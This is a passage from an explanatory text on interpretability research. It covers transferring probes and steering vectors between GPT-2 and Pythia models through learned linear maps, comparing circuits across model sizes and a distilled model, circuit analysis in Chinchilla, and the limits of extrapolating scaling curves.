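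The simplest solution is to train a new probe on the second model at the same relative depth. State 8 is two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 small, so its counterparts are state 16 in medium, state 24 in large and state 32 in XL. The match is only approximate, so a few states on either side are worth testing too. The control tasks and baselines also need repeating, because a wider hidden state gives the probe more parameters it can use to memorise.

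A new probe can show that the second model represents the property too, but it can't show that the two probes found corresponding directions. To test this, a researcher can learn a map between the two models' hidden states, an approach called model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use a matrix and an offset in each direction:

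**small → medium: h_medium ≈ h_small · P↑ + b↑**

**medium → small: h_small ≈ h_medium · P↓ + b↓**

Researchers run both models on the same ordinary text and train one map from the smaller model's hidden states to the larger model's, and another map back. Training minimises the squared error, with an extra penalty if mapping a state to the larger model and back doesn't return the original state. The maps are trained without labels, so they can't learn the property under study.

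Once the map exists, moving a probe takes one line of algebra. If the probe's score in the small model is h_small · w + c, substituting the second formula gives:

**score = h_medium · (P↓ w) + (b↓ · w + c)**

The vector P↓ w has 1,024 numbers and works as a probe on GPT-2 medium. Without the extra penalty, ordinary least squares finds the map directly. In this code, `S` and `M` hold the states of GPT-2 small and medium for the same tokens in the same order, as 32-bit tensors:

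```python
import torch

ones = torch.ones(len(M), 1)
fit = torch.linalg.lstsq(torch.cat([M, ones], dim=1), S).solution
P, b = fit[:-1], fit[-1]          # medium -> small

w_medium = P @ w                  # w, c: the probe trained on GPT-2 small
c_medium = b @ w + c
```

The four GPT-2 sizes share a tokenizer, so their tokens line up. The sample should contain many times more tokens than the 1,025 rows of the fit, and it should exclude position 0, whose enormous values would otherwise dominate the squared error. If the original probe used standardised states, its weights need converting to the raw scale first.

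Chen and colleagues tested their maps by starting a text in one model and finishing it in the other. They chose the layers whose states correlated best, which matched state 6 of GPT-2 small with state 10 of GPT-2 medium. Matching by relative depth would have given state 12 instead.

| Where the computation runs | Loss on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small throughout | 3.07 |
| GPT-2 medium throughout | 2.77 |
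| Small up to state 6, then medium from state 10 | 3.08 |
| Medium up to state 10, then small from state 6 | 3.35 |
| Medium, with state 10 mapped down to small's space and back up | 2.81 |

The third row is the most encouraging. GPT-2 medium's last 14 blocks can use a state from a different model after only a linear map, and the combination predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small does. However, they can't make up for what GPT-2 small failed to compute in its first six blocks. The last row shows that mapping medium's state to 768 dimensions and back worsens its predictions only a little, so the map preserves most of the information medium needs. GPT-2 small's later blocks evidently can't make full use of that information, since the combination in the fourth row does worse than either model alone.

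The experiment with transferred probes used Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. On average over eight yes-or-no tasks, a probe trained on the smaller model and applied to the larger one through the map was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. This is evidence of a shared configuration in Trott's sense, at least within one model family.

Some properties transfer between models better than others. Chen and colleagues moved sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. They classed a feature as structural if it stayed active when another language model changed a sentence's content but kept its structure, and as a content feature if it didn't. Structural features, such as one that is active at the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Content features, such as those for food or animals, tended to transfer either very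 well or hardly at all. Subject number is closer to the structural group, so it is a good candidate for transfer, although the division between the groups was rough.

The same maps can transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to a hidden state to change what the model writes. Chen and colleagues tested this between two Gemma 2 models, using vectors that make the model answer in another language. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also used such maps to steer a larger Gemma model with vectors from a smaller one.

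Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, with the same tokenizer and training data. GPT-2 and Pythia split text differently, so their tokens don't line up one to one. A map between the two models could use only positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character. If the map failed, the cause might be differences in tokenizer, training text or model design.

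### A shallower copy of GPT-2

DistilGPT-2 is an unusual comparison because its developers started it from six of GPT-2 small's twelve blocks, kept the same width, and trained it to imitate GPT-2's predictions. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examined two tasks with known circuits in GPT-2 small.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, right name scored higher | 94.8% | 35.2% |
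| Indirect object, average logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Later year than the one in the prompt, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |

On the indirect-object task, DistilGPT-2 scores below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, so it tends to choose the wrong one. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the model may favour the name that appears twice. None of the heads compared with GPT-2's name movers shared their preference for the right name.

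The circuit for later years was better preserved in DistilGPT-2. In GPT-2, head 9.1 compares the years, and DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student model moving the mechanism to a shallower layer. A simpler explanation is that head 4.1 started out as a copy of head 9.1. They pair the student's layer 4 with GPT-2's layer 9 by relative depth, and the head number is the same. If so, the head didn't move, and its survival is little evidence about whether an independently trained six-block model would develop a similar head.

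The study shows why relative depth is a better guide than the layer number. It compared hidden states using CKA, which measures whether the same pairs of texts are similar in both models and isn't affected by rotating the axes. The last layer of DistilGPT-2 scored 0.31 against the GPT-2 layer with the same number and 0.79 against GPT-2's last layer. This is an easy case because DistilGPT-2 started with blocks copied from GPT-2 in order. The study also averaged the states over each text, so the very large state at the first position may have influenced the result, especially for shorter texts.

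Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the smaller model's depth. That is plausible, but they studied two circuits in one pair of models. Pythia-70M, which also has six blocks, doesn't learn the indirect-object task either, but it is smaller than DistilGPT-2, so its failure may be due to size rather than depth.

### Another family, and larger sizes within it

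Comparing circuits across model families is difficult partly because searches of a single model can find different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automated circuit search three times on each of several Pythia models, under each of five conditions. Of the connections found under all five conditions, between 60% and 82% appeared in all three searches, depending on the model. Only 1% of the connections specific to one condition did. The connections shared across conditions still tracked the full circuit's predictions from layer to layer almost perfectly. A fair comparison between two models therefore starts with running several searches on each and comparing the connections that recur.

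The circuit found can also depend on how the task is worded. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on versions of the same task that differed in features such as the number of people or the sentence structure. For the indirect-object task, all three models tested had pairs of versions where neither version's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other version. There were no such pairs for arithmetic. If GPT-2 and Pythia seem to use different circuits, the researcher should check that both received the same sentences.

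Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, carried out the broadest comparison with GPT-2's circuits. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training, on four tasks:

- choosing the right name (the indirect-object task)
- completing a range of years with a later year
- choosing "he" or "she" after a name
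- choosing " are" or " is" after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet"

For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Pythia models with 160 million or more parameters used much the same steps as GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. To check each step, Tigges and colleagues switched off the heads thought to perform it, then divided the effect by that of switching off every head that could have supplied the same information. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It also stayed steady through training once the circuit had formed.

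The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while performance on the task held up because other heads took over. In Trott's terms, function and the relations between parts were fairly stable, but position wasn't, even within a single training run.

The circuit also differed between model sizes. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relied on induction heads to detect the repetition, while the larger models used both. This seems to conflict with another result. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that Pythia-160M has no measurable circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. The studies used different tests, and the disagreement may come from how strong an effect had to be to count.

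Copy-suppression heads affect this task differently in GPT-2 small and Pythia. These heads lower the score of a word that already appears in the text and that the model is about to predict. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are heads of this kind. " Mary" is already the leading prediction when they act, so they lower the score of the right answer. In Pythia, both names are strong candidates at that point, and the heads lower the score of " John", which has appeared more often. This helps the model predict " Mary".

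Copy-suppression heads follow the same rule in GPT-2 and Pythia but have opposite effects on the result. A researcher who knew only GPT-2 might wrongly predict that removing these heads would improve Pythia's performance on this task. Whether the heads helped or hurt depended on the output of earlier parts of the model.

Larger Pythia models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. These figures are rough because they come from only six models, and the correlation could partly reflect that larger models have more components to begin with. Researchers can't predict how many heads another model will need from the 26 in the GPT-2 small circuit.

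Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm in detail only for the indirect-object task. For subject-verb agreement, they report that MLPs perform most of the computation and attention heads contribute little. Anyone checking whether GPT-2's way of choosing " are" recurs in Pythia still has to do most of the analysis. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks allow more varied solutions, so models may differ more on those.

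### A model with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods developed on GPT-2-sized models to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It studied multiple-choice questions, which GPT-2 small can't answer. Chinchilla has to work out which answer is correct and then find its letter, and the study concentrated on the second step.

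Logit attribution, inspection of attention patterns and activation patching all worked with little change. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Patching those 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the questions. So the methods scale in the practical sense that they run on a large model and narrow the search to under 1% of its heads and MLPs. The lenses trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama also suggest that interpretability methods can scale.

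The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. Earlier heads collect information from the text of the right answer and help direct the correct letter heads' attention, much as S-inhibition heads direct the name movers in GPT-2 small. In Trott's terms, this is a similarity of relation between circuits for quite different tasks.

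Explaining what these heads compute was harder. They seem to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the letters A to D. Their queries and keys could be reduced to three dimensions without hurting performance, which suggested that they represent something like "the second item in a list". A representation of position alone should work just as well with other labels, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss.

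In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, as measured by patching. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, though self-repair of the kind seen in GPT-2 is one possibility. Outsiders can't follow this up because Chinchilla's weights aren't public.

The study also reported a size threshold that didn't hold in later models. In the Chinchilla family, the ability to pick the right letter appeared somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26%, where guessing gives 25%. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that this was because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training text, and results from later models support that explanation. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, one-fourteenth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, correctly answered all the simple multiple-choice questions in the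 benchmark described in the previous section.

### Extrapolating numbers

It is tempting to measure something in all four GPT-2 sizes, draw a curve through the points and read off a value for a much larger model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined when this works for pretraining loss, the most regular quantity that anyone measures in language models. The usual formula for a model with p parameters trained on d tokens is:

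**L(p, d) = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ**

The first term, ε, is the loss that would remain if model size and training data were unlimited. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

The formula held for models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. Trying 4 settings per model size did not reveal the curve, while trying 256 recovered it accurately. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A difference between a small model and a large one may therefore reflect how well the small one was tuned.

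Even with good tuning, the curves predicted loss reliably only about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Further out, the forecast depends almost entirely on ε, and estimates of ε varied widely from one sample of runs to the next. Lourie and colleagues recommend qualitative comparisons close to the sizes tested. As a demonstration, they trained models with up to 134 million parameters to test whether normalisation should come before or after each step of a block. The results favoured putting it before. The field had reached the same conclusion after nearly three years of work on the question.

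These experiments measured loss, and nobody has shown that probe accuracy or circuit size follows a comparable law. Both may be less predictable than loss, since Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks improved predictably with scale. GPT-2 also provides few data points for fitting a law, with one training run at each of four sizes. XL has about 13 times as many parameters as small, and a researcher would have to extrapolate to 45 times the size of XL to reach a 70-billion-parameter model.

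For a probe, measuring a larger model directly is usually easier than extrapolating from GPT-2. Each hidden state in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 numbers, so the last-token states of 10,000 phrases at one depth take about 330 MB. A researcher can collect them through a shared remote service and train the probe on a laptop. GPT-2 is still useful for deciding which phrases to run, which controls to include and roughly which depths to look at first.
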